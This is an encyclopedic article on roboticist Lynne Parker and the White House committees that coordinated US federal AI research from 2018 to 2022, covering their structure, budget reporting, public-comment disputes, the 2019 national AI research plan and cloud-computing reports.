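# Lynne Parker and the White House committees that coordinated US federal AI research, 2018–2022

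## The council, its AI bodies and Parker's posts

Lynne Parker is an American roboticist who worked on artificial intelligence policy in the White House from 2018 to 2022. For most of that time she co-chaired the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the MLAI Subcommittee), a group of officials from across the federal government. The subcommittee was part of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), and from 2018 it carried out the decisions of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a more senior NSTC body.

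No single US department runs AI research. Science agencies, the military, the intelligence services and the Energy Department each fund their own, and they used the two committees to try to agree on common priorities.

### The council and the office that runs it

President Bill Clinton set up the NSTC by executive order on 23 November 1993. The president formally chairs this cabinet-level council, whose members include the vice president, cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies with large science programmes. In practice, according to the White House website during the first Trump administration, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) oversees the council's work, and the president designates the OSTP director to chair it.

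OSTP is a White House office that Congress created in 1976. It advises the president and senior staff on science and is supposed to make sure that policy is based on sound science. It also coordinates the executive branch's technical work, mostly through the NSTC.

The charter of the National Science and Technology Council lists 21 member departments and agencies, from the Department of Agriculture to the Smithsonian Institution, along with six offices of the president's staff. The council's committees help agencies plan and communicate, advise on priorities that cut across agencies, clear documents written by interagency groups, and direct the smaller bodies under them. Awarding research money is not among their listed functions. When a committee's co-chairs want action on a major research question, they recommend it to the OSTP director for approval. Agencies keep their own budgets, so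 co-chairs have to work mainly by persuading them and drafting documents.

The case for coordinating AI research in particular dates from the last year of the Obama administration. In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council put federal spending on unclassified AI-related research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and saw room for agencies to coordinate it better. The government already coordinated computing research through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme. Several NITRD working groups touched on AI, but none was specifically responsible for coordinating AI research between agencies. The council also expected industry to underinvest in some important areas, because a company cannot capture all the benefit of basic research that everyone can use. Filling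 those gaps with federal money required someone to look at all the agencies' AI spending together.

Two years later the work was just as scattered. In *An Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a cybersecurity workshop, Parker (2018) described some of it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, had just announced $2 billion for AI over several years. The Defense Department was setting up a Joint AI Center. The Energy Department had unveiled Summit, a supercomputer with more than 27,000 graphics processors, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, was building data infrastructure for researchers.

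Such a spread causes trouble with access to computing power, for example. The Energy Department owned the Summit supercomputer, while many of the academics who might want time on a machine like it worked on NSF grants. In *A look inside the White House AI Initiative* (Taufer, 2019), an interview with the computer scientist Michela Taufer, Parker described part of OSTP's task as making computational research accessible "beyond just the big companies". An agency without its own supercomputer needs help from others to do this.

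### The 2016 subcommittee and the first national plan

The Obama administration announced the MLAI Subcommittee on 3 May 2016. Its first co-chairs were Ed Felten, deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. Its members included seven offices of the president's staff and twenty departments and agencies, among them the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration.

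Members also had duties beyond research. They were to follow the state of the art in AI in government, in companies and abroad, and watch for important milestones. They were also to share good practice in the government's own use of AI and consult one another on research priorities.

The subcommittee's first report was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which surveyed the technology and the policy questions it raised. OSTP first held five public workshops and issued a call for comments that drew 161 responses. The subcommittee then wrote the report, and the NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed it and concurred.

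The report advised caution on regulation. If existing safety rules applied to an AI product, such as a self-driving car, officials should first check whether those rules already dealt with the risk, and adapt them only if they did not. The report also covered jobs, fairness, safety and weapons. In the covering letter, OSTP director John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith wrote that machines were very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within 20 years, though they expected machines to overtake people on more and more individual tasks.

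On 15 June 2016 the MLAI Subcommittee directed the NITRD Subcommittee, the National Science and Technology Council body responsible for computing research, to produce a national strategy for AI research. A NITRD Task Force on Artificial Intelligence drafted the plan. The plan's front matter lists the task force's co-chairs as Parker, then director of NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

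The same pages list ten other members of the task force, from bodies including DARPA, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and the National Security Agency, as well as a technical coordinator from the NITRD office. The acknowledgments name another 17 people who helped write, edit and review the text, five of them from NSF. Garris sat on the task force and co-chaired the subcommittee that had ordered the plan. James Kurose, who headed the NSF directorate that included Parker's division, co-chaired the NITRD Subcommittee.

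In 2016, therefore, Parker co-led the task force with Matheny but did not yet chair the MLAI Subcommittee. Biographies have not always made this clear. SC19, a supercomputing conference where Parker spoke in 2019, called her "a co-chair" of the task force, which matches the front matter. *Lynne E. Parker, Ph.D*, an October 2025 profile from the East Tennessee business group ETEC, credits her with having "led the development" of the plan. This fairly describes a co-chair's work but leaves Matheny out.

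The White House released the plan together with the subcommittee's report on 12 October 2016, less than four months after the order to write it. It set out seven strategies:

1. Invest in AI research for the long term.
2. Develop effective ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
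5. Build shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI technologies through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand what workforce AI research needs.

The plan also made two recommendations. One was to study the AI research workforce. The other was to create a framework for carrying out the first six strategies and supporting the coordination of agencies' investments. The plan therefore set the government's research priorities before it was settled how agencies would work together on them. It remained in use after the administration that commissioned it left office. Parker was still presenting its seven strategies as the guide to federal investment in September 2018, and a revised version appeared in June 2019.

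### Parker's posts from 2018 to 2022

Parker came to government from robotics. Her 1994 doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ALLIANCE, a software architecture that let several robots cooperate without a central controller. NIST's *Lynne Parker Biography* calls it the first dissertation anywhere on multi-robot systems. She worked for several years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, joined the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in 2002, and founded a laboratory there to study robot teams and machine learning. She was at the NSF in 2015 and 2016, according to *Dr. Lynne E. Parker*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where she has been an adjunct fellow. She then returned to Tennessee and became interim dean of engineering.

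Parker joined OSTP as Assistant Director for Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, the month Taufer also gives for her move. The Associated Press' undated *Tennessee professor leaving interim dean job for White House* reported that she would start on a Monday and named Mark Dean as the next interim dean. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Mark Dean Is the New Leader of the College of Engineering* (2018) reported Dean's appointment that August. Parker kept her professorship and served at OSTP on detail, the federal term for a loan of staff. SC19 described her as the White House lead for AI policy and said she had helped lead development of the AI executive order that President Trump signed in February 2019.

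It is less clear when Parker took over the MLAI Subcommittee. In June 2018, when the Select Committee held its first meeting, Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* named four leaders of the subcommittee: Kurose for OSTP, Erwin Gianchandani for NSF, Chuck Romine for NIST and J. Stephen Binkley for the Energy Department. Kurose had by then moved to the White House as OSTP's Assistant Director for Artificial Intelligence, the post that Parker took up two months later, and addressed a NIST advisory committee in that role on 5 June (Kurose 2018, *A perspective on Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*). Parker held OSTP's seat on the subcommittee by June 2019, and she was still listed as a co-chair in July 2022.

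The handover most likely happened in August 2018. The NSTC's charter assigns the four chairs to agencies (OSTP, NSF, NIST and the Energy Department), so a co-chair who changes employer gives up that agency's chair. Kurose seems to have given up OSTP's chair this way. According to an undated biography hosted by Government Executive, he returned to NSF after his time at OSTP and was still co-chairing the subcommittee, presumably for NSF. OSTP's chair would then have been free for Parker, his successor as Assistant Director. This is an inference from their careers, not from a notice of appointment, and Parker may have taken the chair some weeks or months later.

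Parker was one of four co-chairs of the MLAI Subcommittee, where she represented the White House. She did not chair the Select Committee above it, whose original co-chairs were NSF director France Córdova, DARPA director Steven Walker and Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy. The White House announced the Select Committee on 10 May 2018, although its website later dated the committee's creation to June, when it first met.

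The Senate confirmed Kratsios as US chief technology officer in August 2019. He later announced Parker and Winter Casey as his deputies, according to FedScoop's *Winter Casey, Lynne Parker named deputy US CTOs*. Parker moved up from the AI post, and Casey had been OSTP's assistant director for international affairs. In 2021 Parker also became founding director of the National AI Initiative Office, which a new law had created within OSTP to support the government's AI programme. She stayed on through the change from the Trump to the Biden administration, which gave the subcommittee some continuity while the appointees above it changed.

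Parker announced her resignation in August 2022. Smith (2022), in *White House, UT alum returns to Rocky Top*, reported that she would start on 6 September as associate vice chancellor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and director of its new AI Tennessee Initiative. She had been at OSTP for four years in all, serving as deputy chief technology officer for about three years at most and as director of the Initiative Office for less than two, though Smith describes her as having spent four years in those posts. The "six years of public service" in some accounts of her resignation evidently includes her two years at NSF.

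### Return to the White House in 2025

Parker had retired from the university by the time President-elect Trump chose her to return to Washington. KnoxTNToday's *Dr. Lynne Parker returning to White House* reported that from January 2025 she would be executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, and counselor to the new OSTP director, Kratsios. She became OSTP's principal deputy director, the second most senior post in the office, and announced on 11 or 12 August 2025 that she was leaving.

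According to MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP*, Parker wrote that she had come back with one goal, to help the office "hit the ground running", and was now "returning to retirement in my beloved Tennessee". ETEC's profile two months later described her as a former White House AI policy leader and associate vice chancellor emerita. It mentioned that the governor had appointed her to Tennessee's AI Advisory Council but did not mention a new federal post.

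## How the three bodies coordinated the agencies

By the summer of 2018, three groups of officials coordinated federal AI research. The Select Committee gave direction, the MLAI Subcommittee organised the work, and a new group of technical staff drafted documents and gathered spending figures. All three depended on the agencies for people and money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NSTC receives no appropriation of its own. In the 2018 fiscal year, agencies contributed $17.1 million to its activities across all fields of science and lent it 17 staff.

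### The Select Committee

In the Select Committee's charter, the National Science and Technology Council defined AI broadly, from machine learning and robotics to biometric identification, and gave the committee five functions:

1. Help agencies plan, coordinate and communicate about AI research.
2. Identify priorities that cut across agencies, including research critical to national security, and recommend options for the administration's research priorities.
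3. Encourage agency programmes, including partnerships with universities and companies, that support competitiveness and jobs.
4. Look for ways to improve federal datasets and to give outside researchers more access to federal data and computing.
5. Work with other NSTC committees and help the groups under it get their documents through the council's clearance.

Most of the committee's functions were to advise and encourage. The fifth probably gave it the most control over the groups below it, because they needed clearance to publish in the council's name.

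OSTP, NSF and DARPA supplied the co-chairs. The charter reserved six seats for agencies. Three went to defence and intelligence officials: the director of DARPA, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). The other three went to the NSF director and under secretaries from the Energy and Commerce departments. The president's staff had four more seats: one each for OSTP and the National Security Council, and two for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget request.

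Defense One named the officials who filled these seats in June 2018. Jason Matheny, Parker's co-chair on the 2016 task force, represented IARPA, and NIST director Walter Copan held the Commerce seat. The agency members ran or supervised research organisations. Although none was a cabinet secretary, this made the committee senior by NSTC standards. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2020 that the council rarely met with the president or cabinet-level officials present, and that lower-ranking staff generally sat on its committees.

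The departments of health, transportation and veterans affairs had no reserved seats, although all three had AI work under way. The co-chairs could invite them, but otherwise they had to rely on the MLAI Subcommittee, whose original membership in 2016 was much wider.

The charter also allowed the committee to take occasional advice from private-sector groups, within the limits of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. That law generally requires panels of outside advisers to meet in public, but it exempts committees whose members are all federal officials. The Select Committee could therefore meet in private, which soon drew complaints.

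### The MLAI Subcommittee

The Machine Learning and AI (MLAI) Subcommittee and the NITRD Subcommittee already existed in 2016, when the MLAI Subcommittee ordered the first national plan from the NITRD Subcommittee. Defense One, however, reported that the Select Committee "established two subcommittees" at its first meeting. In a notice about the June 2018 decisions, NITRD described the MLAI Subcommittee as "recently reconstituted" and gave its new role as the implementation arm of the Select Committee. The only new body was a working group, which OSTP and the Select Committee approved on 27 June.

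The number of subcommittee co-chairs had also grown from two to four, as NSF and the Energy Department joined OSTP and NIST. The Defense Department co-chaired the Select Committee through DARPA but had no co-chair on the subcommittee.

The National Science and Technology Council set out the subcommittee's duties in the revised national plan of June 2019. The subcommittee carried out tasks from the Select Committee, maintained the national research plan, and dealt with policy issues in AI research, testing, standards and education. Its members were "agency AI leaders and administrators", a level below the officials on the Select Committee.

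The subcommittee had two reporting lines. Its formal parent was the NSTC's Committee on Technology, according to the Obama White House's *NSTC Committee on Technology*, and the Congressional Research Service still listed it there in 2020. For AI strategy, it answered to the Select Committee. Both lines may have led to the Committee on Technology. FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* placed the Select Committee inside it, but the Congressional Research Service listed the two committees side by side.

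Parker's June 2019 slides, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, showed a simpler structure, with the Select Committee, the MLAI Subcommittee and the working group beneath OSTP and the NSTC. They left out the Committee on Technology and the NITRD Subcommittee. Parker described the Select Committee as the most senior federal research leadership, the MLAI Subcommittee as senior leaders "with AI R&D budget authority", and the working group as a "community of practice" for AI experts. The subcommittee had no budget of its own, but its members could fund what they agreed on through their own agencies' programmes.

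### The AI working group

The new body, the AI R&D Interagency Working Group (the AI working group), consisted of research programme managers and technical experts. NITRD presented it as the answer to the 2016 plan's call for a coordinating framework. The group's first co-chairs were Henry Kautz of NSF, who ran the division that Parker had headed in 2016, and Jeff Alstott, a programme manager at IARPA.

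The group answered to the MLAI Subcommittee and to the NITRD Subcommittee. In 2020 the two subcommittees belonged to different branches of the NSTC, with the NITRD Subcommittee under the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise. Reporting to NITRD put the group inside a programme that already had staff and a routine for collecting budget data. Agencies paid $3.9 million in the 2018 fiscal year for NITRD's coordination office, which supports all of the programme's groups. PCAST, the president's council of outside science advisers, called NITRD "an exemplar of effective government coordination", though it was judging the whole programme and not the AI group in particular.

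### A task on its way down and back up

The revision of the 2016 plan shows how the three levels worked together. In August 2018 the administration told the Select Committee to update the plan. In September NITRD's coordination office published a request for public comment on the committee's behalf and received nearly 50 responses. Agencies that performed or funded AI research made their own assessments.

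The Select Committee held its second meeting on 30 November. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), members discussed a summary of the public responses, how to use those responses, and how to track whether agencies carried out the plan. They then gave "tasking guidance" to the MLAI Subcommittee and the AI working group. The working group was to draft the new plan and a method for tracking it.

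All three bodies reviewed the comments. The working group reported to the subcommittee, which was responsible for the plan, so drafts presumably went there before reaching the Select Committee. Parker's slides still listed the update as "in process" in June 2019. The plan came out on 21 June as a report by the Select Committee, with a covering letter from its co-chair Michael Kratsios. The process took about ten months, compared with less than four for the original plan.

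In this case the senior officials chose the task and put their names to the result, while the programme managers wrote it. The subcommittee, where Parker sat, connected the two groups. Its co-chairs had to understand what the Select Committee wanted and judge whether the agencies could accept a draft.

### What the 2019 order added

The charter had confined the Select Committee largely to research. In February 2019 the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (the 2019 order) launched the American AI Initiative, a wider programme that also covered regulation, technical standards and training. Section 3 of the order had the committee coordinate the whole initiative and let its co-chairs decide which agencies had to carry it out.

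The co-chairs could choose from agencies that did basic AI research, used AI, gave educational grants or regulated AI applications. Each agency they chose became an "implementing agency" and had to pursue the order's six objectives, which ranged from sustained research investment to protecting American technology from foreign rivals. The heads of implementing agencies that funded research also had to consider AI a research priority. Agencies with regulatory powers had to review those powers and send OMB a plan for following new guidance on AI. Those that gave educational grants had to consider AI a priority in their fellowship and service programmes.

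This power was the closest the Select Committee came to giving orders, and it belonged to that committee's three co-chairs, not to Parker and the other co-chairs of the subcommittee. The executive order still left agencies a good deal of discretion. It required them to consider AI a priority "as appropriate" to their missions and set no penalty for an agency that did little.

Other offices led much of the initiative. OMB was to write the guidance on regulation, in coordination with OSTP and two other White House offices. NIST was to lead the plan for technical standards and consult the Select Committee "as needed". The national security adviser was to organise a plan for protecting American AI technology. The Congressional Research Service described the committee as coordinating "portions" of the order, which reflects the division of labour more accurately than section 3 does on its own.

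The order also gave the committee continuing duties. Agencies that gave educational grants had to send its co-chairs their plans for AI every year. The committee was to provide technical expertise to two other White House bodies: the American Technology Council, on modernising the government's own technology, and the National Council for the American Worker. The order also set deadlines for several one-off tasks.

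### Who controlled the money

Agencies that funded AI research had to report on it twice a year through NITRD. After the president sent a budget request to Congress, each agency explained to the directors of OMB and OSTP how it planned to give AI priority. Within 90 days of Congress approving its funding, the agency named the programmes involved and estimated how much each would spend. The AI working group was responsible for reporting government-wide spending in NITRD's annual supplement to the president's budget.

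The first report came after the president's budget request and the second after the appropriation, so they could influence the next year's budget but not the current one. They also let the White House compare agencies' statements about AI with their spending on it.

The available spending totals are rough and exclude classified research. A Trump White House fact sheet reported that unclassified spending had grown by more than 40 percent since 2015. If the fact sheet used the same definition as the 2016 plan, which gave a figure of $1.1 billion, the new total would be more than $1.5 billion. That growth is measured from three years before the Select Committee existed, so it is a poor guide to the committee's effect. The 2019 order counted applications, computing infrastructure, datasets and standards as AI investment alongside core research, and an agency could raise its total by reclassifying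 existing work.

The three bodies did not change who controlled the budget. The Congressional Research Service describes four steps in OSTP's part of the process. OSTP and OMB set overall priorities, agencies prepare their proposals, agencies negotiate with OMB, and the president and the OMB director make the final decisions. The OSTP director has no direct authority over the agencies or OMB. The Select Committee had its best chance to influence spending at the first step, because its charter let it recommend research priorities and OMB held two of its seats.

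The 2019 order did not change this. It directed research agencies to budget an "appropriate" amount for AI but did not specify a figure. Section 10 preserved the legal authority of agency heads and OMB's role in budget proposals, and made the order subject to the funding Congress provided. In the covering letter to the 2019 plan, Kratsios likewise wrote that the plan did not define specific research agendas for agencies, though it set "an expectation for the overall portfolio". An agency that ignored this expectation might have to explain itself to OMB and its peers, but the Select Committee could not take away its funding.

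### Complaints about public input

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, objected to the committee's closed meetings from the start. EPIC's *White House Organizes Secret Meeting on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out that the public had no access to the June meeting or to the May White House summit where officials announced the committee. EPIC asked Congress to ensure the committee was open to public participation and filed a freedom of information request for records of how the committee was formed.

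On 4 July EPIC and the American Association for the Advancement of Science led a letter to OSTP from six organisations and more than 80 individuals. MeriTalk reported their complaint that the official summary of the summit did not contain the words "accountability", "transparency", "ethics" or "fairness". They wanted OSTP to formally request public comment, including on the harms AI might cause and whether existing law was adequate. ACM SIGAI, the AI group of a professional society for computer scientists, noted while seeking signatures that OSTP had made a similar request in 2016.

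EPIC obtained emails between OSTP and NSF through a records request. According to EPIC (2018), Kratsios wrote in one of them that the summit had been "well received by industry and academia". EPIC noted that he did not mention the public's absence in the email.

The White House published a summary of the June meeting, and Defense One reported who attended and what they discussed, so "secret" was too strong a word for it. The government asked for public comment less than three months after the letter. EPIC (2018) presented this as following its petition, and the timing fits but does not prove that the petition was the cause. Many of the nearly 50 responses raised fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which were the subjects missing according to the letter. In the 2019 plan, the NSTC listed these subjects among the common themes of the responses.

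But the request covered much less than the letter had asked for. It invited comments on the government's research plan, and the 2019 plan deliberately excluded regulation. Someone worried about how police or employers used AI could suggest research on the problem but was not invited to comment on the rules. The public also had fewer ways to take part than in 2016, when OSTP held public workshops as well as asking for comments. In December 2018 EPIC (2018) was still pressing for public input, this time before the House Armed Services Committee. Two months later, the 2019 order met part of that demand by requiring OMB to publish its draft guidance on regulation for comment. The rules for the Select Committee's meetings did not change.

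### Doubts about the council's authority

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2020 that some experts also thought the NSTC had too little authority over the agencies to set a national strategy. Some wanted it to have the same standing as the National Security Council, which has a basis in statute and a larger staff and budget. Others wanted it to issue its own formal directives instead of contributing to other bodies' documents.

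The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and national security, called the existing White House councils "necessary but not sufficient" in Chapter 9 of its 2021 final report. It objected that science, security and economic policy each had a separate council, and that only the president and vice president could settle disagreements among them. It did not single out the NSTC as a failure. The commission saw AI activities across government but no strategy with the organisation and resources to match.

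The commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, which would sit alongside the NSTC and write a national technology strategy. Its members would include cabinet secretaries and the OMB director. Their seniority would have addressed a limit of the Select Committee, whose members could agree on research priorities but were not senior enough to weigh, for example, scientific openness against the risk of losing technology to China.

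The proposal mainly added higher-ranking leadership. The draft order in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Blueprint for Action* would have had the new council "synchronize budgets and strategies" in consultation with OMB, but it also protected agencies' legal authority and OMB's budget role in nearly the same words as section 10 of the 2019 order. A vice president can put more pressure on an agency than an under secretary can, though the agencies and OMB would still have prepared the budget.

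Congress could have gone further and let OSTP move research money between priorities. The Congressional Research Service considered this option and noted that agencies might resist, and that they could receive conflicting instructions from OSTP and OMB. Some agencies might also stop labelling programmes as science and technology to keep them out of OSTP's reach. This would have been a problem for AI, because the White House relied on the agencies' own labels to know what they were spending.

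## What the bodies produced

Between 2019 and 2022, the committees published a national research plan, a survey of federal AI projects, the first agency-by-agency figures for civilian AI research spending, and two reports on cloud computing. The 2019 order also gave the Select Committee several smaller tasks with deadlines, and the outcome of some is still unclear.

### The 2019 plan

The public could comment on the 2016 plan from 26 September to 26 October 2018. NITRD lists 46 responses. Most came from organisations with a professional interest in AI, including Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, several universities and various medical and scientific societies. EPIC, the privacy group that had pressed for a public comment period, also sent one. Only four people are listed without an organisation. The responses were a reasonable guide to what researchers and companies wanted,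 but gave little idea of wider public opinion.

According to the National Science and Technology Council, several respondents from inside and outside government endorsed each of the seven existing strategies, and nobody asked to drop one. The new plan therefore kept all seven, from long-term research to workforce needs. Many respondents also wanted the government to work more closely with companies, which by then were spending heavily on AI. The council added an eighth strategy on partnerships among government, universities, industry and foreign allies.

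The eighth strategy describes four kinds of partnership: single research projects, joint funding of open research, shared research facilities, and training. NSF, for example, was already funding work on the social side of AI jointly with the Partnership on AI, whose members come from industry and civil society.

The update took ten months to prepare, but it kept the 2016 text of the seven strategies and put a shaded box of new material at the top of each. The council acknowledged that some of the older details might be out of date and that the order of the strategies did not reflect their importance. Because the plan's eight headings were broad and unranked, an agency could fit almost any AI project into it without changing what the agency did.

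The plan lists 22 writers. Four came from NSF and two, Parker and Ross Gillfillan, from OSTP. The others worked for bodies including the Navy, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration. The list is alphabetical and does not show who wrote which part. The council credits the AI working group with having "spearheaded" the update. Parker co-chaired the subcommittee responsible for the plan and helped write it, but the size of Parker's contribution is unknown.

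### What the plan contains on safety

Strategy 4 covers safety and security. The box added to it in 2019 reports that researchers had become better at finding ways to make AI systems fail. An attacker can alter an input so that a system misreads it, corrupt the data the system learns from, or extract private information from a trained model. Technical solutions "remain elusive", according to the box. It calls for developers to consider safety at every stage, from the first design to monitoring after release, and for methods of testing and containing AI to keep pace with its capabilities.

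The passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" dates from 2016. Its starting point is that AI systems might one day make substantial changes to their own software, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The writers called for four kinds of research:

- systems that monitor themselves to check that their behaviour still matches their designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
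- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- value frameworks that provably survive a system's changes to itself.

Another passage from 2016 in the same strategy covers a more immediate problem, called goal misspecification. People find it hard to translate their goals into computer instructions, so a system may pursue something its programmer did not intend.

The Trump administration thus kept the Obama administration's wording on long-term safety but added little. The plan's list of recent agency programmes under Strategy 4 mostly concerns nearer-term problems. IARPA had announced two programmes on AI security in December 2018, and DARPA followed with one on deceptive inputs in February 2019. The Transportation Department had issued guidance on automated vehicles, and the Defense Department had made AI safety part of its strategy. The plan gives no example of agency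 work on value alignment, though its list was only a selection and some agency may have funded such work.

The plan also deliberately left out regulation. It argued that an AI system needs assurance of safe operation before it is widely used, but it treated this as a research problem and proposed no rule requiring developers to provide that assurance. Even the Transportation Department's guidance was voluntary. By May 2019, fourteen companies had published their own assessments of how they built safety into automated driving.

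### Counting projects and money

The White House published a progress report on federal AI research on 20 November 2019, five months after the plan. UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019) reproduces the press release and a note from Henry Kautz, co-chair of the AI working group, in which he says his NSF division was "deeply involved" in the work. The White House report arranges projects by strategy, then sector, then agency, according to the summary in NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*. It covers 23 agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds*.

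A programme manager can use a survey like this to look up which other agencies fund work on, say, medical imaging, and contact them before starting something similar. The survey can also show that at least one agency is working on each strategy.

The report is poor evidence that the committees changed anything. It covers the years from 2016, but the Select Committee first met in June 2018. It describes its entries as "highlights" that fit the plan, so readers could easily miss failed projects and neglected subjects. A project can match a strategy because the plan influenced it or because the strategy was broad enough to include what the agency already wanted to do. NITRD nonetheless concludes that federal investments had produced breakthroughs "revolutionizing our society for the better", which a selection of successes cannot establish.

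Joint programmes are better evidence of cooperation, because they show that agencies had agreed to work on the same thing. NSF and DARPA were running a programme on energy-efficient hardware for machine learning that encouraged their researchers to form teams. NSF also planned several research institutes with the departments of agriculture, homeland security, transportation and veterans affairs. But agencies can arrange joint programmes without a coordinating committee, and neither example comes with an account of what the Select Committee or the MLAI Subcommittee contributed.

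The committees also tried to measure spending. In 2019 NITRD published the first agency-by-agency figures for unclassified, non-defence spending on AI research. The total for the 2020 fiscal year was $973.5 million, according to the American AI Initiative's first annual report, which Parker signed with Kratsios in February 2020. That total was useful as a baseline for later years, but comparing it with the 2016 plan's figure of $1.1 billion for 2015 does not show growth or decline, because the earlier figure was not limited to civilian research.

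The annual report also described the president's budget request for 2021, which included more than $850 million for AI at NSF, an increase of over 70 percent. The administration wanted to double non-defence AI spending by 2022. These were proposals to Congress, so they show the White House's priorities rather than the money agencies received.

### Cloud computing, from order to result

In the 2019 order, the Trump administration gave the Select Committee 180 days to recommend to the president how federally funded AI researchers could make better use of cloud computing. The committee was to work with the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies.

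Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage over the internet. A university group without a large machine of its own can therefore start work quickly and use new hardware as the companies install it.

Six months after the deadline of 10 August 2019, the annual report by Parker and Kratsios still described agencies as "exploring" what was limiting their use of the cloud. Its section on the subject did not mention the deadline or any report to the president. The National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* is dated 17 November 2020, more than 15 months after the deadline.

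The president may have received an earlier version privately, although Kratsios's letter to him at the start of the published report does not mention one. The report cites a National Institutes of Health (NIH) document last updated in May 2020, so work on the text continued long after the deadline.

The Select Committee made four recommendations:

1. Agencies should run pilot projects using commercial clouds for AI research and share what they learn.
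2. Researchers should have better training in using the cloud.
3. Agencies should identify good ways to manage users' identities, including single sign-on, which lets a person reach several services with one login.
4. Agencies should adopt practices that let AI software run on different companies' clouds without rewriting.

The MLAI Subcommittee was to set up a task force for each of the last three within 90 days, by 15 February 2021. The training task force was to publish its findings within 180 days. The subcommittee was also to report every year on the pilots and plan how to evaluate whether federal spending on commercial clouds was helping AI research. It would have needed staff from the agencies to do this work.

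Eight people wrote the report, including two of the subcommittee's four co-chairs (Parker and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF) and two GSA officials. All eight, along with two additional writers, worked on the follow-up, the National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support AI R&D*, which appeared in July 2022.

It does not mention the three task forces. They may have met without publishing anything, or the subcommittee may have dropped them in favour of its broader 2021 review, in which it collected agencies' experiences and drew up a vision for future cloud use. The change of administration may have contributed, since the deadline fell less than four weeks after President Biden took office.

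As part of that review, the subcommittee worked with Internet2, a nonprofit technology organisation serving research and education. Internet2 held three meetings in August and September 2021 and published a paper on the results in October. At the meetings, officials from around ten agencies talked to Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft about costs, technology, training and the web portals researchers use to get access. The agencies could raise shared problems with companies able to fix some of them, but those companies also had an interest in selling more cloud services.

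The pilots made the most visible progress. By 2022 an NIH programme called STRIDES was supporting more than 2,700 academic and medical institutions. After a year, the US Geological Survey's cloud programme had supported 29 uses of AI, four of which had gone into regular operation. One of these identified bat species from sound recordings. The Air Force Research Laboratory had used its cloud platform to train AI on advanced chips that were very difficult to buy.

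The 2020 report deserves only limited credit for this. STRIDES and NSF's cloud programme both predate the report, which cited them as examples. The Geological Survey was not among the agencies it listed, so the Survey's programme could be a response to the recommendation that other agencies try pilots, but the 2022 report does not connect the two. The subcommittee did carry out one part of that recommendation by collecting and publishing agencies' lessons.

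The 2022 report gives less evidence of progress on the other three recommendations. It mostly describes problems that the task forces were supposed to address and suggests further work on them. Some agencies had trained their users, but the subcommittee still called the workforce a "critical limiting factor", and few federal employees held industry certificates in cloud systems. Identity checks on users still caused delays. Software that moved easily between companies' clouds was a goal for the future, and the report proposed that agencies support open-source tools to make it possible.

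The subcommittee learned that computing prices varied from project to project and that researchers could accidentally use up their credits by choosing the wrong settings. Officials were also unsure which categories of appropriated money could pay for which kinds of computing. The subcommittee suggested that agencies combine their purchasing power and share ways of preventing overspending.

The 2022 report does not contain the evaluation called for in the 2020 report. It lists benefits such as faster access to new hardware, but does not compare the cost of renting cloud services with the cost of running government or university machines. It gives agencies much more information on how to run a cloud programme than on whether to have one. By suggesting a guide to choosing between cloud services and supercomputers, it acknowledges that agencies still needed help with that decision.

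### The order's other deadlines

The Select Committee had a role in four other dated tasks in the 2019 order, though it led only one of them.

| Deadline | Task | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2019 | OMB and the Select Committee investigate what makes federal data hard to use for AI research | The February 2020 annual report lists barriers; completion date unknown |
| 12 May 2019 | The Select Committee advises the NSTC's education committee on AI skills | Unknown |
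| 11 June 2019 | OMB, working partly through the Select Committee, updates guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code | Unknown |
| 10 August 2019 | NIST issues a plan for technical standards, consulting the Select Committee as needed | Issued in August 2019 |

The barriers in the annual report range from inconsistent file formats to privacy and intellectual property. For example, the Transportation Department had sponsored a study that recorded more than 5.4 million trips by over 3,400 drivers, which would be useful to anyone developing automated vehicles. The public could see summaries, but researchers needed ethics training to use the detailed records. NSF and the Federal Highway Administration were studying privacy techniques that would let people use the data remotely. The order was meant to encourage this kind of practical result, but the annual report describes the research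 as still under way.

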